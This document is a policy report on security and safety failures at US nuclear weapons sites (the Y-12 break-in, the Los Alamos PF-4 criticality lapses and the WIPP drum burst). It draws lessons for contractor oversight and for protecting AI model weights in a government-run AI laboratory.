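The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for weapons, had a reputation as one of the country's most secure sites. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the outer wall of the building that holds the plant's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and hammered on it.

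The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) described a series of failures:

- A camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months.
- A detection feature that would probably have caught the activists at the first fence was not working, and nobody knew for how long. Staff had tested only whether the device was sending a signal.
- An officer using another camera had the activists on screen but did not notice them.
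- Guards who heard the hammering assumed that it came from maintenance workers.
- The first guard to arrive took a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

Two companies shared responsibility for security. Babcock & Wilcox Y-12 operated the plant, including its cameras and alarms, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. Guards often learned that equipment was broken only when they tried to use it. The guard company had raised many concerns about a new security system, but the plant operator's project manager treated many of them as improvements to make later.

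Federal officials knew about much of this. They received the same daily list of broken equipment as the contractors but did not work out what the faults meant together. They told the inspectors that, under NNSA's system for supervising contractors, they could "no longer intervene" to speed up repairs if the operator had a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to check an alarm. One official said they had instructions not to report on "how" the contractors did their work.

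Under NNSA policy, federal staff had come to treat Ramey's division between the government's "what" and the contractor's "how" as a reason not to act on a fault they could see. The model did not require this. NNSA also rated security at the plant highly, based on site office reports that relied on the contractors' self-assessments. After NNSA told the plant to plan for a smaller security budget, the guard company had stopped its nightly interior patrols.

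After the break-in, NNSA put the guards under the plant operator and asked it to explain why it should not lose its contract. The plant repaired most of the critical equipment and added barriers. A month later, a federal inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in a guard company vehicle, and the test and its answers had gone to many of the company's employees. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat but doubted the contractors' accounts, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). Federal officials were also at fault for emailing the test to contractors for comment without clear instructions to keep it secret, as the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* explains.

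Kirk Garland, the guard who first responded to the break-in, lost his job. POGO, an advocacy group that investigates government misconduct, objected in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he was being punished for the failures of a whole system. The federal inquiry's description of his response is damning, but POGO's complaint has some force, since people above him were responsible for the broken camera and the cancelled patrols.

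### Intrusions over the network

Known intrusions since 2023 have affected both contractors and federal agencies. In 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a commercial file-transfer program, to take records from the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant and from Oak Ridge Associated Universities, a department contractor. That November, hackers took personal data on more than 45,000 people from a cloud personnel system that Idaho National Laboratory used.

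In July 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and hit at least 100 organisations. A Department of Energy spokesman confirmed that NNSA's network was hit, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). The attackers also hit the Kansas City plant, which Honeywell operates and which makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in US nuclear weapons.

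Whether Honeywell was to blame depends partly on when the attackers got in, and accounts differ. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers breach Kansas City nuclear weapons facility via Microsoft SharePoint flaws* dates the breach to August, weeks after Microsoft issued patches on 19 July. If so, the plant had been slow to install them. But ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* gives 18 July as the date of the first attacks, before any operator, public or private, could have installed the patches. Eberly's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* reports that the attackers reached office systems but not production controls. It is unclear whether the attackers worked for the Chinese state or were Russian criminals.

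Agencies that run their own systems have had similar trouble. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that hackers got into an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2026. They also breached an Air Force cloud system, according to *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (SecurityWeek, 2026). Reportedly, neither breach affected classified systems.

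These cases give little evidence that federal employees would protect a network better than a contractor would. They suggest that separating the most sensitive systems from ordinary office networks limits the damage from a breach, although officials may not know about or may not disclose intrusions into classified systems.

### How far private operation was to blame

Universities or companies have run all three weapons laboratories under contract throughout their history, so there is no federally run weapons laboratory to compare them with. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board instead compared them with the space agency NASA and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It called the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort", in which both agencies had produced good science with respectable security. The comparison is weak because neither agency designs nuclear weapons,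 DARPA mostly pays other organisations to do research, and a private university runs one of NASA's main laboratories.

Science and secrecy would also conflict in a laboratory staffed by civil servants, because scientists make progress by sharing ideas. Fuchs benefited from the same openness that helped the project succeed. But private operation can make the conflict harder to manage when the operator's staff see security as something the government imposes on them.

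The clearest weakness of the contractor model is that it adds organisational boundaries. At Y-12, one company maintained the cameras, another employed the guards, and federal officials thought they had to leave repairs to the operator. Each boundary gave people a reason to assume that someone else was responsible for a problem. NNSA removed the boundary between the two companies by combining the contracts, but the boundary between the operator and the government is part of the model.

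The boundary between the department and its contractors can also be useful, because federal inspectors have less reason to hide an operator's failures than their own, and the department can fine a company more easily than itself. This advantage depends on having enough inspectors. In October 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that staff losses at NNSA had reduced its oversight of nuclear material security. An audit that year also identified eight areas for improvement in the department's own cybersecurity and IT management, according to *Audit Identifies 8 Improvement Areas in DOE Cybersecurity & IT Governance Program* (Edwards, 2026).

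### Protecting model weights

Model weights are harder to protect than plutonium in several ways. An inventory can reveal missing plutonium, but copying weights leaves the originals in place, as when Lee copied the weapons codes. Using a stolen bomb design also requires nuclear material and factories, whereas using stolen weights requires only enough suitable computers, which many governments and companies already have. However, weights lose value faster than bomb designs because better models soon replace them.

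Model weights are useful only when they are loaded on running machines, whereas a warhead can serve its purpose while locked in a bunker for years. Engineers also need regular access to those machines. Encryption can protect the stored files, but the processors must decrypt the weights to use them.

A laboratory that trained models only for government use could keep them on an air-gapped network, which would prevent direct theft over the internet. It would still have to guard against insiders, portable drives and compromised equipment, and to protect the unclassified systems around the network. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that AI training and collaboration tools often run on these less restricted systems, and that each new partner gives attackers another way in.

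A model that serves the public cannot be fully cut off, because its answers have to leave the building. The laboratory could instead limit how much data leaves. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, for a total of 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 10 gigabits per second, copying takes about 27 minutes.
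- At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18 days.

Limiting how fast data can leave the laboratory gives staff more time to notice a theft of the model's weights, and federal inspectors could check the limit without understanding how the model works. But a popular service may need to send out more data than a strict limit allows, and an attacker could compress the weights or steal only the most useful parts.

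The methods used to account for classified media would only partly work for model weights. The laboratory could keep a register of every authorised copy and block the ports staff could use to make others. But a register cannot be used to detect unrecorded copies, and the 2004 shutdown showed that a careless one can lead to a costly search for something that never existed. Automatic records of who opened or moved the files, and a rule that two people must approve any transfer, would be more useful.

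Clearances would help protect against insiders, but people who are not US citizens generally cannot get them, and AI developers, like the wartime laboratory, rely heavily on researchers from abroad. The laboratory could require clearances only for staff who can copy the weights or change the security systems, and let other researchers use the model through a restricted interface. This would not protect the methods used to train the model, which researchers can remember and pass on, as Fuchs did. Giving each researcher access to only some of those methods would protect them better but would slow the research.

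Government ownership of a laboratory would make its model weights legally easier to classify than a private company's, provided that the contract gave the government the weights. The Atomic Energy Act's automatic secrecy does not cover AI models in general, but the government can classify sensitive national security information that it owns or controls.

Many of the other protections do not require the government to own anything. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven sets of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. One of their four options is a law requiring high-risk AI developers to meet security standards, with inspections, independent government attempts to break into their systems, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach. They judge that this option would provide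 the most security but also impose the heaviest burden on companies. A more limited, voluntary arrangement could offer developers government help with testing their defences and vetting their staff.

Whoever owns the laboratory, inspectors should test its security by trying to copy the model weights, using both an outside attacker's methods and an ordinary employee's access. The operator should not know when the test is coming or what it will involve.

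## Criticality safety lapses at the Los Alamos plutonium facility

The operator of PF-4, the Los Alamos plutonium facility, has to protect workers from the plutonium as well as guard against its theft. PF-4 is the only place in the United States that makes pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Its workers have repeatedly put more plutonium in one place than the safety rules allow. None of these incidents started a nuclear chain reaction, but the weaknesses behind them halted most work in the building in 2013, and the restart took more than three years.

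### How a criticality accident happens

When a plutonium atom splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other atoms. In a small piece of plutonium, most neutrons escape before they split anything, so the reaction dies out. If enough neutrons stay inside, each split causes at least one more and the reaction sustains itself. An accidental chain reaction of this kind can kill people in the room with a burst of radiation, though it does not explode like a bomb.

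Whether a chain reaction starts depends partly on the mass and shape of the plutonium, because a ball has less surface for neutrons to escape through than a thin sheet of the same weight. Pieces that are safe apart can exchange enough neutrons to start one when they are close together. Nearby water, including the water in a person's hands, makes a reaction more likely because it reflects neutrons back into the plutonium and slows them down, and slow neutrons split atoms more easily.

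In December 1958, workers at Los Alamos emptied four tanks into one, which then held about 3.1 kilograms of plutonium in 160 litres of liquid, according to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory. When a chemist, Cecil Kelley, switched on the stirrer, the liquid changed shape and the tank went critical. Kelley died about 35 hours later. Two Los Alamos physicists had already died after accidents during experiments in 1945 and 1946. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, counted at least 60 criticality accidents worldwide and 21 deaths in its investigation *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017). One accident in Japan in 1999 killed two workers, and the authorities told 310,000 people to take shelter.

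Before a new operation begins, specialist engineers must show that the plutonium will stay below the critical point, in normal operation and after any "credible" mishap. The industry standard leaves the meaning of "credible" to professional judgement. The engineers then set limits, such as the most plutonium a glovebox (a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves) may hold. The laboratory posts these limits on the glovebox, and workers must check them before they start.

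Some controls are physical, such as a metal spacer, but many are only instructions. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal body that reviews safety at defence nuclear sites, found heavy reliance on instructions at the three sites it examined for its *Nuclear Criticality Safety Review* (2025). Instructions are classed in the Department of Energy's own standard as the least reliable type of control. According to the industry standard quoted in the review, criticality accidents in industrial plants have resulted from failures to anticipate what might happen, and none from a faulty calculation.

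### The 2011 photograph

On 11 August 2011, a PF-4 worker set out to have eight newly cast plutonium rods photographed. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Management Concern* (2011), the official report on the event, records that he did not have permission to use that glovebox and did not read the limits posted on it. He took the rods out of the canisters that kept them apart, then moved four of them across the glovebox so that all eight would fit in the picture. This exceeded the limit on plutonium in one place, by about 25 per cent according to the Center. He also propped some of the rods on a metal spacer that was supposed to separate the two groups.

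A colleague who was leading the project walked in, noticed the problem and suggested that the worker put everything back, which he did by hand. This broke another rule, which requires workers who find too much plutonium in one place to stop, move at least 15 feet away and wait for specialists, because reaching in can make a chain reaction more likely. Meanwhile, others in the room kept casting plutonium, and some did not learn of the problem for 20 to 30 minutes. The specialists walked ten minutes to a car park, searched its three floors for their vehicle and arrived about an hour after the discovery.

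Doug Bowen, who led the specialists, told the Center that senior managers had delayed calling them because they feared publicity. He remembered getting a call about 90 minutes after the discovery, but according to the laboratory's timeline, his office heard within about 20 minutes. The slow response may therefore have been due more to poor preparation than to concealment.

The Center called the event a near-disaster. The laboratory classed it as a level 3 infraction, on a scale where level 1 is the most serious, although one of its safety officials told staff it was the most severe in years. Safety limits include a margin, so exceeding one by 25 per cent does not make plutonium go critical, but the laboratory's report does not include a calculation of how much margin was left. Bowen said the workers "got lucky" because they could have brought in more material. The event was alarming mainly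 because several controls failed within minutes and only a colleague's arrival stopped it.

The laboratory attributed the mistakes largely to training. The worker usually handled tiny quantities, had never seen such a spacer and had watched the same plutonium sit safely in one place during casting. Each group certified its own staff, and the quarterly skills check could consist of watching them move material once. Broderick and Davis (2011) told the Safety Board in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending August 19, 2011* that managers planned to pause work the following Monday and retrain everyone in the building. The laboratory had marked all nine of its corrective actions complete by August 2012, but PF-4 still shut down ten months later.

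### The specialists leave

Bowen said that 12 of the 14 criticality specialists left within about a year and a half of the photograph. A federal expert group reported in April 2012 that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management". Bowen said an official from URS, one of the companies then running the laboratory, had told him it did not need a criticality safety programme. The official did not respond to the Center, but a former senior NNSA official had heard similar accounts of the official's attitude.

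The programme had been weak for years before the photograph. DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* (2018) traces its problems to at least 2005, when NNSA found that the laboratory relied on its specialists' personal knowledge and did not meet federal requirements. The laboratory wrote an improvement plan in 2006 but never fully carried it out, partly because it lacked staff.

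Also in 2006, the Safety Board concluded that the laboratory, which had ten criticality engineers, needed more than three times as many. The laboratory's head of high-hazard operations replied that the laboratory "does not believe an inadvertent criticality is credible", though one had killed Kelley there in 1958. In September 2007, Safety Board members found much more material in PF-4's vaults than the inventories showed. The laboratory closed the building for a month and told the department that it had set up a board to fix its criticality problems. Three years later, the department could find no record that this board had met.

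### The 2013 pause

In May 2013, Safety Board staff found that some plutonium operations had inadequate criticality evaluations and others had none. Around the same time, four federal specialists took their concerns to Neile Miller, NNSA's acting head. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017), Miller telephoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended an immediate shutdown. McMillan was reluctant because he thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working, but he agreed and paused all of PF-4's programme work on 27 June 2013. A later NNSA bulletin recorded that only "a single junior qualified criticality safety engineer" was left.

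McMillan told staff that a pause of less than a year would do no significant harm to the laboratory's work. He allowed many low-risk tasks to resume that November, but the formal restart of other operations began only about a year into the pause. The laboratory declared the restart complete in September 2016, more than three years after the pause began. Some work with plutonium in liquids was still off limits, and in 2025 the Safety Board's staff noted that some of it had been idle for more than a decade.

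An internal laboratory study estimated that a full shutdown cost up to $1.36 million a day in lost productivity. The laboratory also missed 29 planned tests of pits from existing warheads, and its first attempt to resume testing, in 2016, destroyed a pit without producing useful results. The laboratory had made no new pits for the arsenal since 2011, so the pause was not the only reason for the shortage.

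The Department of Energy rates criticality safety at each site every year. Green means that a programme meets expectations, yellow that it needs improvement and red that it falls short. The Department of Energy's *2017 Annual Metrics Report to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2018) gives these figures for Los Alamos:

| Fiscal year | Rating | Qualified specialists | Average experience (years) | Specialists lost | Infractions |
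|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Yellow | 8 | 10 | 4 | 25 |
| 2016 | Red | 9 | 8.8 | 1 | 24 |
| 2017 | Red | 9 | 6.25 | 5 | 31 |

The laboratory's staffing plan called for the equivalent of at least 25 qualified specialists. In 2016, the laboratory was the only one of 24 sites with a red rating.

The department said the laboratory was improving despite its ratings and had extra precautions in place. But at the start of fiscal year 2018, 242 of its roughly 400 criticality evaluations still did not meet modern standards. The Safety Board's staff thought PF-4 could operate safely if workers followed the extra precautions, but had little confidence that the laboratory would meet the standards within five years.

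### Reporting and its limits

On 16 August 2017, Safety Board staff watched a PF-4 crew cast plutonium and found the work formal and careful. The next day, the same crew skipped a required checklist and moved an object into a glovebox that already held plutonium metal, exceeding the glovebox's limit. In May 2018, workers put plutonium salts in a glovebox whose posted rules allowed only metal or oxide. Managers then learned that workers routinely stored salts there, even though operations in that room had passed two federal readiness reviews. The Safety Board's staff concluded that people in PF-4 worked to a higher standard when someone was checking.

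The laboratory replied that the August incident was not a criticality accident. "Our workers self-reported the fact that certain administrative limits were exceeded," a spokesman said, adding that there had never been any risk of one (Oswald, *LANL*, 2017). The laboratory suspended the workers' qualifications until they had retrained. NNSA officials also said the amount of plutonium was well within safe parameters (O'Neill, *NNSA*).

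The laboratory was probably right about the physical danger, given the safety margin in the limits. Its argument about reporting also had some merit, because a site that looks hard for mistakes will record more of them. The Y-12 plant recorded 37 infractions in 2017, six more than Los Alamos, and still received a green rating, though Y-12 used a different scale of severity. At Los Alamos, the operator identified 16 of 21 breaches of criticality standards in 2015 and all 31 in 2017.

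But those figures do not include breaches that nobody recognised. The workers who stored the salts thought they were allowed to, because the posting did not explicitly forbid it, and the man who arranged the photograph did not know he had done anything wrong. Self-reporting works only if workers understand the rules well enough to notice when they break them.

### The record under Triad

When Triad took over in November 2018, the laboratory had 25 full-time criticality staff, but only 11 were fully qualified. A departmental review in 2021 warned that specialists were leaving at about 16 per cent a year, while Triad had planned for 10 per cent. The number of qualified engineers, not counting subcontractors, fell from 19 to 11 by the end of 2022.

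In February 2021, workers put fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction in the right conditions, into a transfer box and exceeded its criticality limit. The following month, a torn glove released contamination onto the skin of three workers. Wyland (2023) reported in *Los Alamos National Lab contractor cited for 2021 violations* that PF-4 also had two water spills that year. In January 2022, radioactive material escaped from another glovebox system.

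NNSA has cited Triad twice over these events. It cited the previous operator, Los Alamos National Security, in 2015 for problems dating back to 2006.

| Date of notice | Operator | Subject | Violations | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Los Alamos National Security | Criticality safety programme | 1 at level I, 5 at level II | None |
| May 2023 | Triad | Four events in 2021 | 5 at level II | None |
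| October 2023 | Triad | Glovebox release in January 2022 | 5 at level II | None |

*DOE Issues Preliminary Notice of Violation to LANS for Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reports that the 2015 notice quoted an internal assessment that managers usually answered criticality problems with "band-aid solutions", paperwork or worthless training. The Center reported that NNSA had considered a fine of more than $500,000. In its *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2015), NNSA said it had taken earlier fee cuts and corrective work into account. In its *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2023) on the 2021 events, NNSA said it did not fine Triad because the contractor's fee had been "substantially reduced", and it gave the same reason that October.

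The department's ratings have since improved, and NNSA (2024) told the Safety Board that no site was rated unsatisfactory for the 2023 fiscal year. However, the department had introduced a new grading method, so the improvement does not prove that Los Alamos had become safer. NNSA still listed the loss of specialists there as a concern.

The Safety Board's staff found no imminent criticality hazard when they reviewed Los Alamos, Y-12 and the Savannah River Site in 2024, and they were encouraged by a new hands-on training centre at Los Alamos. But only 11 per cent of the workers who handled plutonium and similar materials in the PF-4 area, and 9 per cent of their supervisors, had been qualified for more than five years. These figures exclude experience that some of them had gained elsewhere.

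These newer workers are handling a growing workload as pit production expands. Triad began phasing in round-the-clock operations at PF-4 in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos plutonium facility moves into 24/7 operations, DNFSB reports* (2025). In February 2026, NNSA approved a new PF-4 safety basis, the set of documents that defines the building's hazards and controls. ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026) noted that routine breakdowns continued as the laboratory prepared for more plutonium work.

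The Safety Board's resident inspectors described several incidents in weekly reports from the first half of 2026 that did not involve criticality but show how well people followed the rules. DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026) praised workers who stopped work and reported it when they unexpectedly found plutonium fragments under an old cutting tool. In April, a torn waste bag spread contamination along a corridor, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). In May, workers blocked off a ventilation duct without telling the operations centre, so staff there did not take the required precautions. They discovered the omission the next day and declared a safety violation, DNFSB reported.

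### Why the lapses continued

The Center attributed the lapses to managers putting production, and the bonuses attached to it, ahead of safety. An expert group commissioned by the laboratory reached a similar view in late 2013, linking nine weaknesses in the safety culture to a "production focus". The photograph does not fit this explanation well, because nobody needed the pictures that day and the rods were due to stay in the glovebox for at least another month.

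Profit cannot have been the original cause either. NNSA found the programme deficient in 2005, when the University of California still ran the laboratory without commercial partners, and all three criticality deaths at Los Alamos happened under the University. Production pressure more plausibly explains why the problems lasted so long. The improvement plan would not have produced any pits, and in 2018 a former head of the criticality division estimated that it would take about 25 person-years of work on top of daily operations.

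The loss of specialists probably did the most to prolong the shutdown. A new criticality engineer needs about 18 months to qualify and up to five years to become proficient, so the laboratory could not quickly replace those who left. A government-owned AI laboratory could face the same problem if the people who test its models work for the operator, because they could all resign and the government could not order them to stay.

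The operating contract alone does not explain the lapses. Private operators also ran Livermore, Sandia and Y-12, and all three received green ratings in 2017. Livermore and Sandia do much less work with plutonium than Los Alamos, but Y-12 processes large amounts of weapons uranium. The problems at Los Alamos also continued after the operator changed in 2006 and again in 2018, and its security weaknesses had likewise continued after the 2006 change.

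Federal oversight was slow. NNSA identified the central problem in 2005 but let the laboratory miss one deadline after another until 2013. From 2015 to 2017 the agency had one qualified criticality specialist overseeing Los Alamos, though its 2016 analysis found that it needed more. Yet federal specialists pressed for the shutdown when the laboratory's director wanted to keep working. By late May 2026, NNSA's field office at Los Alamos had about 75 per cent of its planned staff. Managers there expected to lose several more people within months, many of whom helped oversee Triad's safety work. DNFSB noted that the staffing plan did not account for the faster pace of work at the site.

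## The 2014 radiation release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

Plutonium work at Los Alamos produces radioactive waste. On 14 February 2014, a drum of this waste burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), an underground repository in south-eastern New Mexico. Nobody died and the radiation doses were low, but WIPP closed for nearly three years. The laboratory had packed the drum with the wrong kind of cat litter, and several organisations had missed the mistake.

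### From Los Alamos to burial

The Department of Energy mined WIPP out of a thick bed of salt, 2,150 feet below the desert near Carlsbad. It holds transuranic waste from the weapons programme, meaning waste contaminated with elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium and americium. At Los Alamos, this waste is mostly clothing, tools, rags, debris and soil. The country has no other deep repository for it, so when WIPP closes, waste awaiting disposal has to stay at the sites where it is stored.

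In January 2012 the department agreed with New Mexico to move 3,706 cubic metres of waste from Los Alamos to WIPP by 30 June 2014. The work passed through several hands:

1. Los Alamos National Security (LANS), the company then operating the laboratory, stored the waste and wrote the procedures for treating it.
2. EnergySolutions, a subcontractor, treated the waste and repacked the drums.
3. The Central Characterization Project, which WIPP's operator ran, checked and certified that the waste met WIPP's rules.
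4. The operator, Nuclear Waste Partnership, buried the drums.

Two branches of the department oversaw the contractors. NNSA supervised LANS through its field office in Los Alamos, and the Office of Environmental Management supervised Nuclear Waste Partnership through a field office in Carlsbad. The New Mexico Environment Department issued the hazardous waste permits for both sites.

### How the wrong absorbent got into the drums

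Some of the drums held nitrate salts, a residue of plutonium processing. Nitrates are oxidisers, which supply oxygen and can keep a fuel burning without air. Workers added an absorbent to soak up liquid in the waste. Clay is a safe absorbent because it does not burn, but an absorbent made from plants is a fuel.

The laboratory had already used an unsuitable absorbent, a carbon-based polymer. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Remediation of Selected Transuranic Waste Drums at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2014) cites an official from the Difficult Waste Team, a specialist group, who told inspectors that the laboratory and both field offices had been notified in 2012 to stop using the polymer with nitrates. In May 2012 the team recommended "Kitty Litter/Zeolite clay" as an acceptable absorbent. Zeolite and ordinary cat litter are both mineral. The laboratory adopted the recommendation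 in July, but in August it issued a procedure that specified "an organic absorbent (Kitty Litter/Zeolite)", and workers then used a wheat-based litter.

The procedure's writer told the inspectors that he had worked from handwritten notes and had never received the team's paper or the laboratory's decision. An EnergySolutions official said the Difficult Waste Team had approved organic litter at a meeting. The team's official denied using the word "organic" and did not believe anyone else had used it. EnergySolutions also said its job was to carry out the laboratory's procedures, not develop them.

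Staff responsible for industrial hygiene, quality assurance, engineering and radiation protection reviewed the new procedure, but the laboratory did not require anyone to check whether the ingredients would react. Its environmental reviewers concentrated on permits but missed that some of the treatment fell outside the laboratory's permit. A laboratory official said the list of reviewers on the signature page was often filled in beforehand.

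In September 2012 the laboratory sent the revised procedure to the Central Characterization Project. The project raised no concerns, and its agreement with the laboratory did not require a reply. Its records still described the absorbent as "kitty litter (clay)", so it was certifying the waste using an outdated description.

A year later workers began adding a liquid to neutralise acid in the drums. One of its ingredients reacted strongly with oxidisers. The product's safety sheet listed no incompatible materials, but it included an instruction to check the sheets for any chemicals used with the product. The laboratory approved the liquid without reviewing its ingredients.

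### The fire and the release

On 5 February 2014, nine days before the release, a salt-hauling truck caught fire in the WIPP mine. The fire did not set off the drum. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *WIPP Technical Assessment Team Issues Final Report*, investigators traced the reaction to the drum's own contents and ruled out an external cause. But the department's accident investigators faulted Nuclear Waste Partnership's handling of both events.

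Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum, number 68660, in December 2013. Slow chemical reactions, or microbes growing in the litter, probably warmed the mixture enough to start faster reactions, which produced more heat. Hot gas built up until it forced the drum open and carried radioactive material into the mine.

An air monitor sounded an alarm at 11.14 pm, when nobody was underground and 11 people were working on the surface. The ventilation system automatically redirected the mine's exhaust through filters. But two dampers that were supposed to close off a route around the filters were designed to allow leaks of up to 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute. The filtration fan was rated at 60,000 cubic feet a minute, so up to 1.7 per cent of the air could escape unfiltered.

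The response was slow. At 11.42 pm the control room disabled the monitor, the only one working underground, because it appeared to be malfunctioning. Staff did not measure the exhaust samples until the next morning, and managers told people on the site to shelter indoors at 9.34 am, more than ten hours after the alarm. Tests later found low levels of internal contamination in 21 people. Only 11 people were on the surface when the alarm sounded, so at least ten of the 21 must have arrived afterwards.

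Monitoring stations also detected traces of plutonium and americium outside the site. The Environmental Protection Agency calculated a public dose of less than one millirem a year, according to BTW Media. Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

### What the investigators found

The Department of Energy's Accident Investigation Board published its findings in two phases. The first, *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), covered how radioactive material had reached the outside air. Investigators could not yet enter the mine and suspected that a falling roof or a loose roof bolt had broken a container. In May 2014 a visual inspection confirmed that a drum from Los Alamos had burst. The second, published in April 2015, explained why the drum had burst.

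| | Phase 1: the escape from the mine | Phase 2: the burst drum |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | At least one waste container broke open underground | Nitrate salts and organic material reacted in drum 68660 |
| Root cause | Managers at Nuclear Waste Partnership and the Carlsbad field office did not fully understand or control the hazard | LANS did not properly apply its permit and federal instructions, and the two federal field offices did not ensure that its procedures were sound |
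| Contributing causes | Eight, including poor maintenance, emergency response, safety culture and federal oversight | Weaknesses in contractor and federal work at both sites and in both branches of the department |

The board concluded in Phase 1 that the unfiltered release was preventable. Since 2008, WIPP's safety documents had not counted the underground ventilation as equipment needed to protect workers. Planners had assumed regular inspections of the mine roof would prevent any large release. As a result, the dampers did not have to meet nuclear standards, and staff could switch off the air monitors without approval from safety officials. The latest revision had dropped 15 of 22 possible accidents without clear justification. One, a roof fall in an active part of the mine, was removed by mistake, and the Carlsbad field office did not notice.

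A Technical Assessment Team of experts from several national laboratories studied the chemistry separately. Its *Investigation of Incident at Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2015) concluded that drum 68660 was the only source of the contamination and that the drum's contents were chemically incompatible. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mix of cat litter, salts blamed for accident at nuclear waste storage* (2015), the team could not establish exactly what had started the reaction but thought the arrangement of materials inside the drum had probably played a part.

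Later modelling in the Savannah River National Laboratory's *Waste Control Specialists Technical Review Team Report* suggested that a restricted vent could have let pressure build up and triggered the runaway reaction. This supported the idea that the drum was not fundamentally different from others treated the same way. In September 2014 there were 713 drums of nitrate salts: 508 at WIPP, 86 at Los Alamos and 119 at a commercial site in Texas. The department therefore had to regard the error as a danger in hundreds of drums. Los Alamos took four years to plan and complete the treatment of its drums, Weapons Complex Monitor reported in 2018, when those in Texas were still untreated.

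### The closure and its cost

WIPP began burying waste again in January 2017. The closure disrupted clean-up elsewhere, and by September 2017 it had put the department at risk of missing its legal deadline to remove transuranic waste from Idaho by the end of 2018 (Barber, 2017, *DOE Idaho Might Miss 2018 Waste Deadline After WIPP Outage*).

Estimates of the cost vary mainly because they cover different things. Nuclear Waste Partnership put the direct cost of the release at about $23.5 million by the end of August 2014. A month later the department expected to spend about $242 million to restart WIPP and up to $551 million to restore full operations, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Full Scale WIPP Operations May Not Resume Until 2019* (2014). GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Nuclear Waste* (2016) that the restart was about $64 million over the original estimate and nearly nine months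 late, partly because the schedule allowed no extra time for known risks. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes GAO as reporting that pressure to meet the restart deadline had contributed to poor safety practices.

The same group put the direct clean-up cost at $640 million, based on a July 2016 change to the operator's contract. This is the most useful figure for the recovery itself, but it excludes the full replacement of the ventilation system, which was first estimated at $288 million. *DOE must do better managing risk on WIPP ventilation project, GAO finds* (Leone, 2022) reported that by March 2022 the replacement's cost had risen sharply and its expected start had slipped from 2023 to 2026. A wider estimate of nearly $1 billion, in the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015), included likely delays at other sites.

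### What the contractors lost and who paid

NNSA invoked the contract clause for the most serious failures and paid LANS $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million in fees for the 2014 fiscal year. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* puts the fixed portion of the possible fee at about $17 million, so the cut included money that doesn't normally depend on performance. NNSA also refused LANS a one-year extension and cancelled another that LANS had already earned, shortening the contract's potential length by two years. The government later replaced LANS through a competition.

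Nuclear Waste Partnership received $561,266, about 7 per cent of a possible $8.19 million. The Department of Energy's *FY14 Fee Determination Scorecard* sets out the calculation:

- The company had earned $1,425,750 before any penalties.
- The department took away 25 per cent, then gave back $53,219 for progress on recovery, leaving $1,122,531.
- It then cut the remainder in half.

The penalties therefore cost the company only about $864,000, while it lost nearly $6.8 million by not earning the rest of the available fee, much of which depended on burying waste and completing maintenance. Despite the accident, the department rated its performance on environment, safety and health "Satisfactory" and, before the penalties, allowed it half the money for that category. The following year the company earned about 86 per cent of its available fee, according to the Department of Energy's *Waste Isolation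 Pilot Plant Contractor Receives 86 Percent of Available Fee* (2016).

The Department of Energy also cited both companies for breaking its nuclear safety rules but imposed no fines, because they had already lost so much in fees and, in LANS's case, contract time. Together they lost about $65 million in fees, roughly a tenth of the $640 million clean-up estimate.

In December 2014, New Mexico proposed penalties of $36.6 million for 24 violations it found at Los Alamos and $17.7 million for 13 at WIPP, according to OK Energy Today's *Feds Settle Nuclear Violations with New Mexico* (2016). The Department of Energy and LANS at first argued that the state had no legal authority to impose the Los Alamos fine. In January 2016 the parties settled for projects worth about $74 million, then the largest settlement between a state and the department (Associated Press (2017)).

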